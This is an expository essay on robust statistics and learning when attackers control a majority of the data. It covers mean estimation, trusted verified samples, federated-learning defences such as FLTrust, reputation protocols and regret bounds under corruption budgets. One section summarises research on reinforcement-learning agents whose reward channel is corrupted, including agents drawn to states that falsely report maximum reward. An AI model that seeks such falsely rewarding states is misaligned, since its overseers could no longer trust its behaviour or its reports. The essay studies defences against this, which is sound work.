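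The number of samples the learner needs depends on the shape of the noise. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, using characteristic functions, which describe how strongly a distribution varies at each frequency. Adding noise to the centres multiplies their characteristic function by that of the noise, so the learner can recover the centres' function by dividing by the noise's. The division is reliable only at frequencies where the noise's function is not close to zero. If two possible centres are a small distance t apart, the attacker can cancel the difference between them only at frequencies below about ε/t. The characteristic function of a bell curve may already be tiny near ε/t.

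| Shape of the noise | Reports that suffice for an error t | Effect of halving t |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | exp(C(ε/t)²) | raised to the fourth power |
| Laplace (a sharp peak) | ε²/t⁴ | 16 times as many |
| Uniform (sharp edges) | 1/t | twice as many |

C is a constant, and the table leaves out other constants and logarithmic factors. For a bell curve, the number of reports needed starts to grow very rapidly when t falls below ε. The median already achieves an error of about ε, so the learner needs far more reports to improve on it.

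For some kinds of noise, an error of the order of the attacker's share remains even with unlimited data, as it does under Huber contamination. For example, noise with a density proportional to (sin πx/πx)² has a characteristic function that is zero above a certain frequency, so the data contain no information about the centres at higher frequencies.

### Two meanings of "oblivious"

In the regression model, an oblivious attacker chooses his errors without regard to the inputs. Elsewhere in robust statistics, "oblivious" means that the attacker commits to his corruption before the sample is drawn. An attacker who sees the sample first is called adaptive.

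An attacker can be oblivious in the second sense without being oblivious in the first. Before seeing the sample, he could decide to add 3 minutes for every extra kilometre in 90% of the reports. His errors would then depend on the distance, and those reports would show a slope of 5 instead of 2. In *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, Bateni and Dalalyan (2019) use "oblivious" in the second sense and let the attacker base his plan on full knowledge of the honest distribution.

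Blanc and Valiant's equivalence result concerns only the second sense. Blanc, Lange and colleagues had conjectured the equivalence in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2022), after proving two special cases. One case covers every method that uses the data only through estimated averages. Without modification, such methods work about as well against an adaptive attacker as against one who commits in advance. As far as Blanc and colleagues knew, every statistical algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

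Other methods need a simple modification. For example, a method might output "yes" if the number of drivers who approve of a traffic scheme is an exact multiple of 100. An attacker who commits in advance can hardly affect this output, but one who sees the answers can control it by changing at most 50 of them. The modified method collects a much larger sample, which the attacker may corrupt, and then runs the original method on a random part of it. The attacker cannot predict how many of his changes will be in that part. Blanc and Valiant proved that this works for every method and every standard type of corruption.

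They conclude that keeping a dataset private does not make it much more robust than publishing it. But the polynomial increase in sample size can be very large. For a method that uses n data points, their proof requires a sample of order n⁴(ln k)²/τ⁴, where k is the number of values the attacker can choose from for each point and τ is the acceptable change in the method's behaviour. For a method that uses 100 yes/no answers, with τ = 0.1, that is about half a trillion answers, ignoring constant factors.

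Some increase is unavoidable. Suppose the city wants to know how many different cars use a road, out of a million possible number plates, and records 3,000 sightings. If 100,000 cars use the road, about 45 pairs of sightings will match, compared with 4 or 5 pairs if all million do. An attacker who sees the list can delete one sighting from each matching pair, about 1.5% of the data, and make the road seem to have far more users. An attacker who must choose which plates to delete before seeing the list cannot target the matches. Blanc and Valiant prove that for m possible plates, about √m sightings are enough against the attacker who chooses in advance, while the one who sees the list forces the learner to collect about m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hiding the sample can therefore help a learner who has a fixed amount of data, but it does not raise the share of corrupted data he can tolerate.

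### Would an attacker accept these limits?

The regression model assumes that the attacker is ignorant and also that he adds an error to a true journey time. He has no reason to restrict himself to adding errors. If he invents whole reports instead, the model fails even if he ignores distance. Suppose 90% of the reports give exactly the time for the average route, whatever the distance. Then 90% of the ratios are zero, so the median is also zero, and the city would conclude that extra kilometres take no time.

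The learner cannot always detect such a violation from the data. Suppose all distances are within one kilometre of the average, the true slope is 2, and honest errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 minute. If the learner instead considers a false line with a slope of 5, the honest 10% of reports have errors between −4 and 4 minutes that depend on distance. An attacker who knows the distances can choose the other 90% so that, at every distance, the errors around the false line are spread evenly between −4 and 4. The data then fit the oblivious model perfectly, with a slope of 5 and a quarter of the errors within a minute of zero.

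Mean-shift contamination doesn't restrict an attacker who types in numbers either, since he can leave out the low ones. It would restrict an attacker who had to send real cars through real traffic, because he could choose their routes but not their random delays. The learner cannot impose the same limit by adding noise to the reports, because added noise only destroys information.

A better defence is to control what the attacker can know. Suppose the city assigns routes to drivers at random, and hostile drivers must commit to the times they will report before they learn their routes. Their times are unrelated to distance, so any real relationship between time and distance in the data comes from the honest drivers. If 10% of drivers are honest and the true slope is 2, the average slope in the data is 0.2. The city learns that longer routes take more time, and could calculate how much more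 if it knew what share of drivers were honest.

Both models suit natural errors better. Suggala and colleagues apply theirs to noise with very heavy tails, treating the extreme values as the corruption. One example is the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. If a clock sometimes fails in a way unrelated to the length of the journey, independence is a reasonable assumption, and nobody needs to know how often the clock fails. Mean-shift contamination comes from multiple testing, where a researcher runs many tests at once. Most of the results share one unknown centre, and the exceptions have different centres but similar noise. A set of stopwatches, a few of which start late by some fixed amount, would also fit.

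Suggala and colleagues also mention click fraud in advertising and fake ratings in recommendation systems. Their model would fit bots that inflate advertisements' click counts at random. Neither model covers a seller who buys fake ratings for his own products, because he chooses the inputs as well as the outcomes.

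## Using a small amount of trusted evidence

When a hostile majority has produced several explanations that fit the data equally well, more data from the same source cannot help the learner choose between them. The learner needs information that the attacker does not control. The city can create such information by assigning routes at random after hostile drivers have committed to their times, or it can collect a few reports that it knows to be honest. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) argued that earlier defences in federated learning failed because they had no "root of trust". Any participant could be malicious, so the learner had nothing to check the others against.

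A very small amount of trusted data can be enough to identify the honest group. In the example of five equal groups of journey times, centred on 30, 150, 270, 390 and 510 minutes, suppose the city sends one of its own employees on the journey and it takes 41 minutes. An honest report lands 60 minutes or more from the true centre only about twice in a billion times, so the honest group must be the one around 30. The city could not have known this from the reports alone. It can now average the 200 reports in that group, which gives an estimate with a typical error of only 0.7 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the employee's time alone.

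### Choosing from the list

Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model. Besides the untrusted data, the learner receives k verified points known to come from the honest process. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The model is meant for crowdsourced datasets and unreliable sensors, where someone can carefully check a few records but not all.

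They expect about log m verified points to be enough to choose from m candidates. For a list of about 1/α answers, this gives the figure of roughly log(1/α) in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time*. The reasoning behind it is short. Suppose honest data follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction, one candidate is exactly right, and any two candidates are at least D apart. The learner picks the candidate nearest to the average of the verified points. He prefers a particular wrong candidate only if that average strays at least D/2 from the truth in the wrong candidate's direction, which has probability at most exp(−kD²/(8σ²)). With m candidates, the probability of any mistake is at most m times this. To keep it below δ, he needs

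k ≥ (8σ²/D²) log(m/δ).

Each extra verified point cuts the bound on the error probability by the same factor, so the learner can handle many more candidates with a few more points. The table shows how many verified points are enough for the learner to choose correctly from 1/α candidates with 95% probability.

| Honest share α | Candidates | 2σ apart | 5σ apart | 10σ apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
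| 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 34 | 6 | 2 |

Hopkins and colleagues make what looks like a stronger claim, that a single clean sample can be enough to select the right answer from the list. As the last column shows, both claims can be true because one clean sample is enough when the candidates are far enough apart.

One point can also be enough when the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, a verified point lands nearer to a particular candidate at distance D or more from the truth than to the truth with probability at most 4σ²/D². With 1/α candidates, the probability that this happens for any of them is at most 4σ²/(αD²), which is 1/9 when D is 6σ/√α. The learner does not need to separate candidates closer than this, because even the best candidate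 on the list may be wrong by an amount of order σ/√α. With probability around 8/9, then, a single verified point is enough to choose an answer about as accurate as the list can guarantee. The learner needs more points to be more certain, or when he knows enough about the honest data to get a list of more accurate candidates that lie closer together.

Hopkins and colleagues add that the single sample may be far too noisy to estimate the mean by itself. Suppose each report lists times on 10,000 routes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes in every direction. One verified report is typically 1,000 minutes from the true average in straight-line distance. It can still distinguish between five candidate averages that are 134 minutes apart, because only the noise along the lines joining them matters, and that noise is about 10 minutes on each line.

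The two models are closely related. Charikar and colleagues point out that any method that needs k verified points can also produce a list of answers from untrusted data alone. The learner draws k untrusted points at random, treats them as verified, records the answer, and repeats. If α is 0.2 and k is 3, all three points are honest once in 125 draws on average, so a list of 373 answers has a 95% chance of including one based only on honest points. The list's length grows as (1/α)^k.

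### What a few verified points leave unsettled

Verified points help the learner choose an answer but do little to make it more accurate. Charikar and colleagues' lower bounds on the error apply with or without them. A learner with enough verified points may do better by ignoring the untrusted data. The average of k verified points in d dimensions has an error of about σ√(d/k), while the best answer on the list has an error of about σ/√α in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the untrusted data improve this guarantee only if k is less than αd. With an honest share of 0.2, that means fewer than 20 verified reports for 100 routes, or 2,000 for 10,000 routes. For a single route, the untrusted data help only if the attacker makes a mistake, such as putting his false groups far from the honest one.

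A result of Charikar and colleagues allows the same comparison for prediction problems whose loss depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. They use the untrusted data to narrow the possible weights to a small ellipse, and then need only one verified point. Their error bound contains a factor of 1/√α, compared with √d for a learner without the untrusted data. The bound can fail if the verified point is unusual. If the honest data have bounded q-th moments, allowing for a point t times further out than normal reduces the probability of failure to t^(−q). For t = 3, this probability is 1/9 with q = 2 and 1/81 with q = 4.

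Verified points also have to cover something the candidates disagree about. In the earlier classification example, two rules disagreed only about a bridge that carries 10% of journeys. A verified report from any other road doesn't help determine which rule is right. If the city checks journeys at random, it needs to check 29 for a 95% chance of including one that crosses the bridge. If it can choose which journey to check, one trip across the bridge is enough.

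### Users who know their own experience

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) relies on a kind of trusted evidence that every honest participant already has. In each round of the model, two users can interact if both agree. Each learns his own payoff, which lies between −ρ and ρ, but not his partner's. Users then report their payoffs, and dishonest users may report anything. One side of the interaction can also be a film, a restaurant or a merchant.

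His main example is a community whose members do each other favours. Suppose that with each favour the giver loses 1 unit of value, and the receiver gains 4 units half the time and nothing otherwise. If Alice says she did Bob a favour and he gains nothing, he cannot tell whether he was unlucky or she never helped. Other members cannot tell whether Bob is lying when he says he gained nothing.

Christiano's guarantee compares the total payoff of any group of users who follow the protocol with what they would have earned by interacting only with each other. With N users and T rounds, the group's payoff is at most of order ρ(NT²)^(1/3) below that benchmark. If there are k rounds per user, each dishonest user adds at most about ρk^(2/3) to the honest users' combined loss. This bound grows more slowly than k, so the average loss per round falls towards zero as k increases.

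*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) states that the protocol works even if a "supermajority" of users are malicious, but a small honest minority may have to wait a long time to benefit. In the example above, if a fraction α of users are honest, each honest user gains about αk from favours and loses up to about 4k^(2/3)/α to manipulation. Ignoring constants, the bound guarantees a net gain only after about 4,000 rounds per user if half the users are honest, and after 64 million if a tenth are. Christiano also proved that no protocol can reduce the loss per dishonest user below order ρ√k. A protocol that achieved this limit would reduce these figures to 256 and 160,000 rounds.

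The protocol assigns each pair of users a probability of interacting, which starts at 1. After each interaction, a learning algorithm uses the reported payoff to adjust these probabilities. If an honest group were earning much less than it could by keeping to itself, it would benefit from a fixed adjustment that brought its members together and cut them off from outsiders. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment, so such a large improvement cannot remain available for long. This reasoning applies to every group at once, so the protocol doesn't need to identify who is honest.

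The swap argument doesn't apply here because it requires one answer for everybody. Suppose half of a navigation app's users praise a shortcut and the other half complain about it. The app can send only the users who praise it down the shortcut. Honest users then get advice that fits their own experience, whichever half they belong to.

The protocol needs verifiable identities. Christiano acknowledges that his bounds are too weak to discourage an attacker who can create accounts freely, since each new account may add to the damage. He suggests that refundable deposits might help. He also assumes that honest users will report truthfully, although a user can gain by understating their payoffs.

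*Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (Christiano 2017) gives tighter bounds for systems that recommend actions to users. If a share ε of the users are manipulative and each user makes k decisions, the extra loss per user is about √(kε). If the system also has data on who is friends with whom, the bound can use the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative instead of ε. If half of all users are manipulative but only 1% of honest users' friends are, the bound falls by a factor of about seven, which gives some protection even to users who make only one decision.

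### Rewards that may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies learners that, unlike the honest users in Christiano's model, cannot trust their own experience. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states, receives a reward in each, and tries to maximize its total reward. In the paper's model, the observed reward can differ from the true one in some states. One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum reward.

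Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that without limits on corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every possible world has a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The worst-case regret of any agent is therefore at least half that of the worst agent. As in the swap argument, the robot cannot tell whether the false reward comes from the shower or from baking cakes.

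Assuming that few states are corrupt is not enough by itself to protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They then construct environments with two corrupt states in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret close to the maximum (0.99 per step with 100 risky states). A Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true rewards does just as badly. One corrupt state appears to give a high reward but gives almost none, and the best state is also corrupt and appears worthless. The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never receives evidence that the observed reward is false. An attacker who controls 2% of the world can do nearly as much harm as one who controls all of it, because the agent seeks out the state he has made attractive.

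Everitt and colleagues solve this problem with what they call decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that observes 0 in state A and 1 in state B cannot rule out that the true rewards are both 0 or both 1. Now suppose the agent can observe both rewards from each state, and from both it sees 0 for A and 1 for B. If either observed reward were false, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent knows that the observed rewards are true.

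The agent can learn every true reward if each state is observable either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. Because at most q observers are wrong, a majority vote among more than 2q gives the right answer. Feedback from a safe state can be trusted without a vote, so even if 99 of 100 states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the rewards from one safe state that provides feedback on the others. After that, its average regret falls to zero.

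The proof guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. With 100 states, two actions and an average of at most 10 steps between any two states, the upper bound is about 42 trillion steps, largely because the proof assumes that the agent explores at random.

Decoupled feedback could come from stories about good and bad behaviour, or from a person who occasionally evaluates a situation with care. Everitt and colleagues considered both safer than ordinary rewards, but warned that they can be corrupted too. For instance, an agent that learns from stories might find a state in which it hears only stories about its own greatness.

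### A clean dataset on the server

Federated learning provides the most direct tests of whether trusted data can protect against a hostile majority. Many clients, such as phones, train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server. The server combines the updates and sends the new model back. A malicious client can send any update. Methods that combine updates by a median or trimmed mean need an honest majority, as do some recent methods. *ProDiGy* (2025), for example, assumes that attackers can see every honest update and plan together, but that they control fewer than half of the clients.

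Another approach is to give the server a small clean dataset. An early method, Zeno, ranked updates by how much they would improve the model on the server's own sample. FLTrust uses the direction of the updates. In each round, it does the following:

1. The server computes its own update from the clean dataset.
2. It gives each client a trust score, equal to the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees.
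3. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Cao and colleagues tested this with fewer than 100 clean examples. On a dataset of handwritten digits, with 60% of clients colluding in an attack designed against FLTrust, the final model misclassified 4% of test images, the same as an ordinary federated model with no attackers. An attack designed against Krum, a method that picks the update closest to its neighbours, raised Krum's error from 10% to 90%.

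A rough calculation shows why attackers have so little power even when they are a majority of clients. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are honest, each has a trust score of 0.8, and their individual differences cancel out. The other 60 are attackers who want to push the model sideways. Updates at right angles to the server's get a trust score of zero, so the attackers have to push partly in the server's direction to have any influence. They do best at an angle of about 61 degrees from the server's update, which turns the combined update 33 degrees away from it. If 90 of the 100 clients were attackers, they could turn it by 61 degrees, but no number of attackers could turn it by more than 90 degrees.

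Several papers from 2025 and 2026 also report results for hostile majorities. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) group clients by how well their models perform on the server's data. They prove limits on how far the result can be from optimal, and their method needs only one honest client besides the server. *FedGreed* (2025) selects clients one at a time by the same criterion. Neither method needs to know how many clients are malicious. *FedGuard* (2025) was designed for majorities of malicious clients. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) use the server's data to filter out suspicious updates and to train the model further.

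| Method | Trusted data | Malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Fewer than 100 examples | 40–60% in the adaptive tests |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | A dataset on the server | All but one, according to the paper |
| *FedGuard* | 0.01% of the full dataset | 10–90% of 30 clients in the tests |
| Mai and colleagues | 900 images from another source | Over 50% "in some cases" |

The method of Mai and colleagues improved accuracy considerably even though their trusted data were poor. To help classify handwritten characters, the server had 900 images generated from a cursive computer font. For photographs, it had 900 images from a different collection, none of which showed frogs, although the model had to recognise them. The method is a heuristic without a proof, and the attackers in the experiments used a fixed mixture of two standard attacks, reversing updates and shifting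 labels. The experiments therefore do not show how well it would work against an attack designed to defeat it. For example, an attacker who knew that the server had no images of frogs could mislabel only frogs, and the server's images would give no direct evidence of the attack.

### When the attacker reaches the trusted source

All these methods replace the assumption of an honest majority with the assumption that the attacker cannot corrupt some particular source. Cao and colleagues state that the attacker does not compromise the server. The new assumption is often easier to satisfy, since a city that cannot check 10,000 reports may be able to check ten. But the consequences are worse if it is false. An attacker who controls the only verified report can select whichever false group he likes. In FLTrust, if he reverses the server's update, every honest client whose update pointed in roughly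 the right direction gets a trust score of zero, and the server ignores these clients even if they are 99% of the total.

With several verified points, the learner can tolerate some corruption among them, provided he does not average them. He can instead compare the candidates two at a time, counting the candidate nearer to more of the verified points as the winner, and choose the one that wins all its comparisons. Suppose there are five candidates at least two standard deviations apart, and uncorrupted points follow a bell curve. An uncorrupted point is then nearer to a given wrong candidate than to the right one at most 16% of the time, while a corrupted point may always be. To be 95% sure of choosing the right candidate, the learner needs at most the following number of verified points.

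| Probability that a verified point is corrupt | Verified points needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 77 |
| 30% | 292 |
| 40% | about 100,000 |

The method fails at about 41%. If the candidates are much further apart, honest points almost never vote for the wrong one, and the limit rises towards one half. At one half, the attacker can divide the verified points equally between two candidates, and the swap argument applies to those points too. Verification therefore still requires a small attacker, but only among the verified points, which the learner may be able to protect. Everitt and colleagues' result has the same structure, since an agent with no safe state needs a majority of honest observers for each reward.

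Even an attacker who cannot change the verified points may benefit from reading them. Suppose each report covers 100 routes, and the attacker sees the city's one verified report before he writes his own. That report is typically 100 minutes from the true average in straight-line distance. He can centre a false group equally far from the report on its other side, about 200 minutes from the true average. The verified report then lies halfway between the honest group and the false one, so it cannot help the city choose. If he sees ten verified reports, he can do the same with their average, placing the false group about 63 minutes from the true average. The city can prevent this by collecting its verified reports after the untrusted ones have arrived, or by keeping them secret until then.

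## Treating the attacker as part of the environment

Trusted evidence helps only if the learner has a source that the attacker cannot reach. A learner without one can redefine the task as doing well on whatever data arrive, whoever produced them. The learner then does not need to work out which reports are honest or tell the attacker from nature.

### Games against nature

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described statistics as a zero-sum game between two players. Nature chooses the distribution that produces the data, and the statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions. Neither knows the other's choice. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that a decision maker who wants to play safe treats Nature as an adversary, even though it isn't one. He picks the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which Wald called the minimax solution.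 Wald considered this reasonable when the statistician has no prior distribution.

Suppose a driver must choose between an old road that always takes 60 minutes and a motorway that takes 30, or 90 after an accident. The minimax choice is the old road. Wald proved that, under general conditions, a minimax rule is also the best rule for someone with the least favourable prior beliefs, which here put the chance of an accident at one half or more. A driver who knows that accidents happen once a year would find the minimax choice far too cautious. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied several other criteria axiomatically.

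Counting the attacker as part of nature does not by itself defeat the swap argument. Suppose reports are split evenly between 30 and 60 minutes, and the statistician's loss is his distance from the honest average. His minimax answer is 45, which is 15 minutes off whichever half is honest. To avoid this, he has to measure his loss on the data themselves rather than on the process that produced them.

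### Regret and exponential weights

Adversarial online learning treats the attacker as part of the environment over many rounds. In each round, the learner chooses among N options, and the environment assigns every option a loss between 0 and 1. These losses may depend on the learner's algorithm and all its past choices. Every option could have a loss of 1 in every round, so no learner can guarantee a low total loss. A learner can instead guarantee low regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed option in hindsight.

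A standard method is exponential weights, which Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, calls Hedge and also lists under the names multiplicative weights and weighted majority. It gives each option the weight

w = exp(−η × the option's total loss so far),

and chooses an option at random with probability proportional to its weight. The number η sets how fast the learner reacts. With two roads and η = 0.1, one day on which only the motorway is late lowers its probability from 50% to 47.5%. Ten such days lower it to 27%, and fifty to under 1%.

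The expected regret after T rounds is small for every sequence of losses, and the proof needs only two facts about W, the sum of the weights. At the end, W is at least the weight of the best option, exp(−ηL\*), where L\* is that option's total loss. And if the learner's expected loss in a round is m, that round multiplies W by at most exp(−ηm + η²/8), by a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. W starts at N, so if L is the learner's total expected loss,

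exp(−ηL\*) ≤ N exp(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L\* ≤ (log N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side √(T(log N)/2). A learner who does not know T in advance can lower η as he goes, and Ito quotes a bound of √(2T log N) plus a small term for this version. For two roads, this bound is about 118 late days in 10,000, or 1,177 in a million, so the regret per day falls towards zero.

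The honest share α does not appear in this bound because both facts hold for any losses. The theorem includes no honest process, so the attacker's share is undefined.

When the losses are real, this is a strong guarantee against a hostile majority. Suppose 1,000 advisers each recommend a road every morning, and 999 of them work for the attacker. If the learner finds out every evening which roads would have made it late, over 10,000 days it can expect to be late at most about 372 more times than if it had always followed the honest adviser. Christiano's reputation protocol relies on a learning rule with this kind of guarantee. But the hostile advisers can choose when those 372 extra late days happen, and the bound counts every day equally, so it gives little protection if one day matters more than all the others.

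### Low regret on false reports

The guarantee also holds when the losses are false. Suppose an app recommends the motorway or the old road each day for 10,000 days, and receives a report every evening on whether each road was late. Honest reports would show the motorway late on 20% of days and the old road on 60%. But the attacker writes the reports on a random 70% of days, and on those days he reports the motorway late 77% of the time and the old road 3% of the time. Overall, the reports then show the motorway late on 60% of days and the old road on 20%. A world with no attacker, in which the old road really was better, could have produced the same data, so the data don't change the learner's prior odds between the two worlds.

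| Days counted | Motorway late | Old road late |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, as reported | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| All 10,000, under the honest process | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| The 3,000 honest days only | 600 | 1,800 |

According to the reports, each day the learner chooses the motorway adds an average of 0.4 late days to his regret. Since exponential weights keeps his regret to about 118, he can choose the motorway on at most about 295 days. He takes the old road on at least 9,705 days, and under the honest process he is late at least 3,880 more times than if he had always taken the motorway, out of a possible 4,000. His regret on observed losses is almost zero per day, even though he has learned to prefer the worse road.

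Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, explain how both can be true. A learner of this kind offsets large regret on the honest rounds with large negative regret on the corrupted ones. In the example, the old road has 1,200 more reported late days than the motorway on the honest days and 5,200 fewer on the attacker's days, which makes 4,000 fewer overall.

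### Corruption budgets

A learner who wants low regret under the honest process again needs a limit on the attacker. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) introduced the usual limit in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. They studied bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option he chose. In each round, every option draws an honest reward between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change any of these rewards before the learner sees his. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any option's reward, and the corruption budget C is the total corruption over all T rounds.

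Ordinary bandit algorithms can fail even when C is tiny. One common method tries the options in turn and permanently drops any that look clearly worse. If Δ is the gap between the two roads' average rewards, this method needs about log(T)/Δ² trials of each road, ignoring constants, which is 58 trials when the gap is 0.4 and T is 10,000 days. An attacker who controls only those early days, about 1% of the total, can make the algorithm drop the motorway for good.

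If the learner knows C, he can add C/n to his margin of error after n trials of an option, which becomes harmless once n is much larger than C. If he does not know C, Lykouris and colleagues have him run about log T copies of the algorithm. He uses copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so it receives about C/2^ℓ of the corruption. With C = 100, the seventh copy receives less than one unit on average. That copy learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an option, all the faster copies drop it too. With K options, the regret is of order KC times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse options, where Δ is each option's gap from the best one, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that remains when C is zero.

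Gupta and colleagues removed the sum of 1/Δ from the regret due to corruption. Their algorithm never drops an option. It works in periods of increasing length and gives poor-looking options a few trials in each. It bases each period's choices only on the period before, so an early attack loses its influence. The regret is of order KC plus a logarithmic term. They also used a version of the swap argument to prove that regret of order C is unavoidable, even if the learner knows C. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An attacker who swaps the two rewards in a random half of the rounds makes the options look identical. An attacker whose budget is too small to keep this up throughout can do it for the first 2C rounds.

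This additive form, a term that grows more slowly than T plus a term proportional to C, has become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). Related problems have similar bounds. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) gives a bound of order √T + k for k corrupted rounds, with a matching lower bound. The bound in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) also includes an added term of order C.

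The attacker can do more damage if he sees which option the learner chose before he changes its reward. Adversarial bandit algorithms estimate rewards by dividing each observed reward by the probability of the choice that produced it. If the learner picks an option 1% of the time, changing its observed reward by one unit moves that option's estimate by 100. If the attacker must commit before the choice, his change has an effect only 1% of the time, so it moves the estimate by one unit on average. If he sees the choice first, he can save his whole budget for the rare rounds when the learner picks that option, and each unit of change then moves the estimate by 100.

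Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, dealt with this attacker when rewards depend linearly on d features of each option and may themselves change adversarially. They replaced the division by probabilities with an estimate less sensitive to rare choices. For a known C, their regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, and the second term matches a known lower bound. Di and Gu explain that the corruption can't simply be treated as part of the adversarial environment, because it depends on the option the learner drew and because the regret counts clean rewards.

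### When the budget grows with the data

Ito notes that regret on honest losses and regret on observed losses differ by at most 2C, since the corruption can change the learner's total loss and the comparison option's total loss by at most C each. When the attacker is small, a learner can therefore aim for low regret on the observed losses, and its regret on the honest losses will not be much higher. If C is 100, for example, exponential weights guarantees a regret of at most about 318 on honest losses over 10,000 days.

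This link no longer holds when C grows in proportion to T. In the road example, the attacker has to change the motorway's report on about 4,000 days. The table compares the bounds for two options with a gap of 0.4 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

| Problem | Regret measured on | Order of the bound | C = 100 | C = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses visible, no honest process assumed | Observed losses | √(T log N) | 83 | 83 |
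| All losses visible, honest gap Δ | Observed losses | (log N)/Δ + √(C(log N)/Δ) | 15 | 85 |
| All losses visible, honest gap Δ | Honest losses | (log N)/Δ + C | 102 | 4,002 |
| Bandit (Gupta and colleagues) | Honest losses | KC + (log KT)²/Δ | 445 | 8,245 |

A learner who always picked the worse road would have a regret of 4,000 on honest losses, so with C = 4,000 the last two bounds are too large to rule out any outcome. A better algorithm cannot fix this, because Gupta and colleagues' lower bound holds for every C up to T/2. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) considers only budgets up to T and describes these as the nontrivial cases. The first bound is the same for every C.

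The second row is Ito's own result, and shows what a learner gains if most of the data follow a fixed process. With C = 100, the learner's regret is far below the best guarantee available against an arbitrary environment. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) gives a bandit algorithm that adapts to both kinds of environment. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightens its bound, in which the corruption also appears under a square root.

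These bounds apply to average regret, which can be low even when some runs go badly. Lykouris and colleagues proved that for any bandit algorithm with regret of order log(T)/Δ on clean data, there are budgets C for which an attack causes regret of order C with constant probability, even when regret is measured on observed rewards. To achieve such low regret on clean data, the algorithm must rarely try the option that looks worse, and the attacker can make the better option look worse. Runs with negative regret may offset these failures in the average.

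### Attackers of bounded power

Robustness can be defined more generally as good performance against every adversary whose power to mislead the learner stays within some bound. This definition replaces a statement about the average case with one that must hold for all adversaries within the bound. A corruption budget limits the share of the data that the adversary can corrupt, but the bound can also take other forms.

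Suppose the app ranks 1,000 routes by journey time, and the attacker can shorten the displayed times by a total of 1,000 minutes, divided however he likes. He could take all 1,000 minutes off one terrible route, making it look like the fastest. An app that always recommends the fastest-looking route would then recommend a journey 1,000 minutes longer than displayed. If the app instead picks at random from the 100 routes that look fastest, it recommends the terrible route 1% of the time, and the journey is on average 10 minutes longer than displayed. In general, if the attacker can remove B minutes in total and the app picks at random from the top k routes, the journey is on average at most B/k minutes longer than displayed, however he divides the B minutes. Methods that choose at random from the best-looking fraction of options are called quantilizers. Their disadvantage is that when there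 is no attack, the app recommends somewhat slower routes on average than if it always picked the fastest.

Choosing at random protects a single decision better than a long series. If the terrible route stays on the list for 100 decisions, the app has a 63% chance of recommending it at least once. The bound B is also a form of the "small attacker" assumption. If an attacker could shorten every route by 1,000 minutes, B would be a million, and the guarantee would allow an average deception of 10,000 minutes.

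The argument for this approach is that a Bayesian learner, who puts a probability distribution over the possible true journey times and maximizes the expected result, must still choose the right distribution. If the distribution is wrong, the learner may be misled just as badly, and no theorem limits the damage. A critic can answer that choosing the right class of attackers is no easier, which seems correct for the journey times, since there are no better grounds for setting B = 1,000 than for choosing a particular prior. But the adversarial approach has one advantage. Its guarantee covers everything within the bound, so the learner needs to choose only one number instead of a whole distribution.

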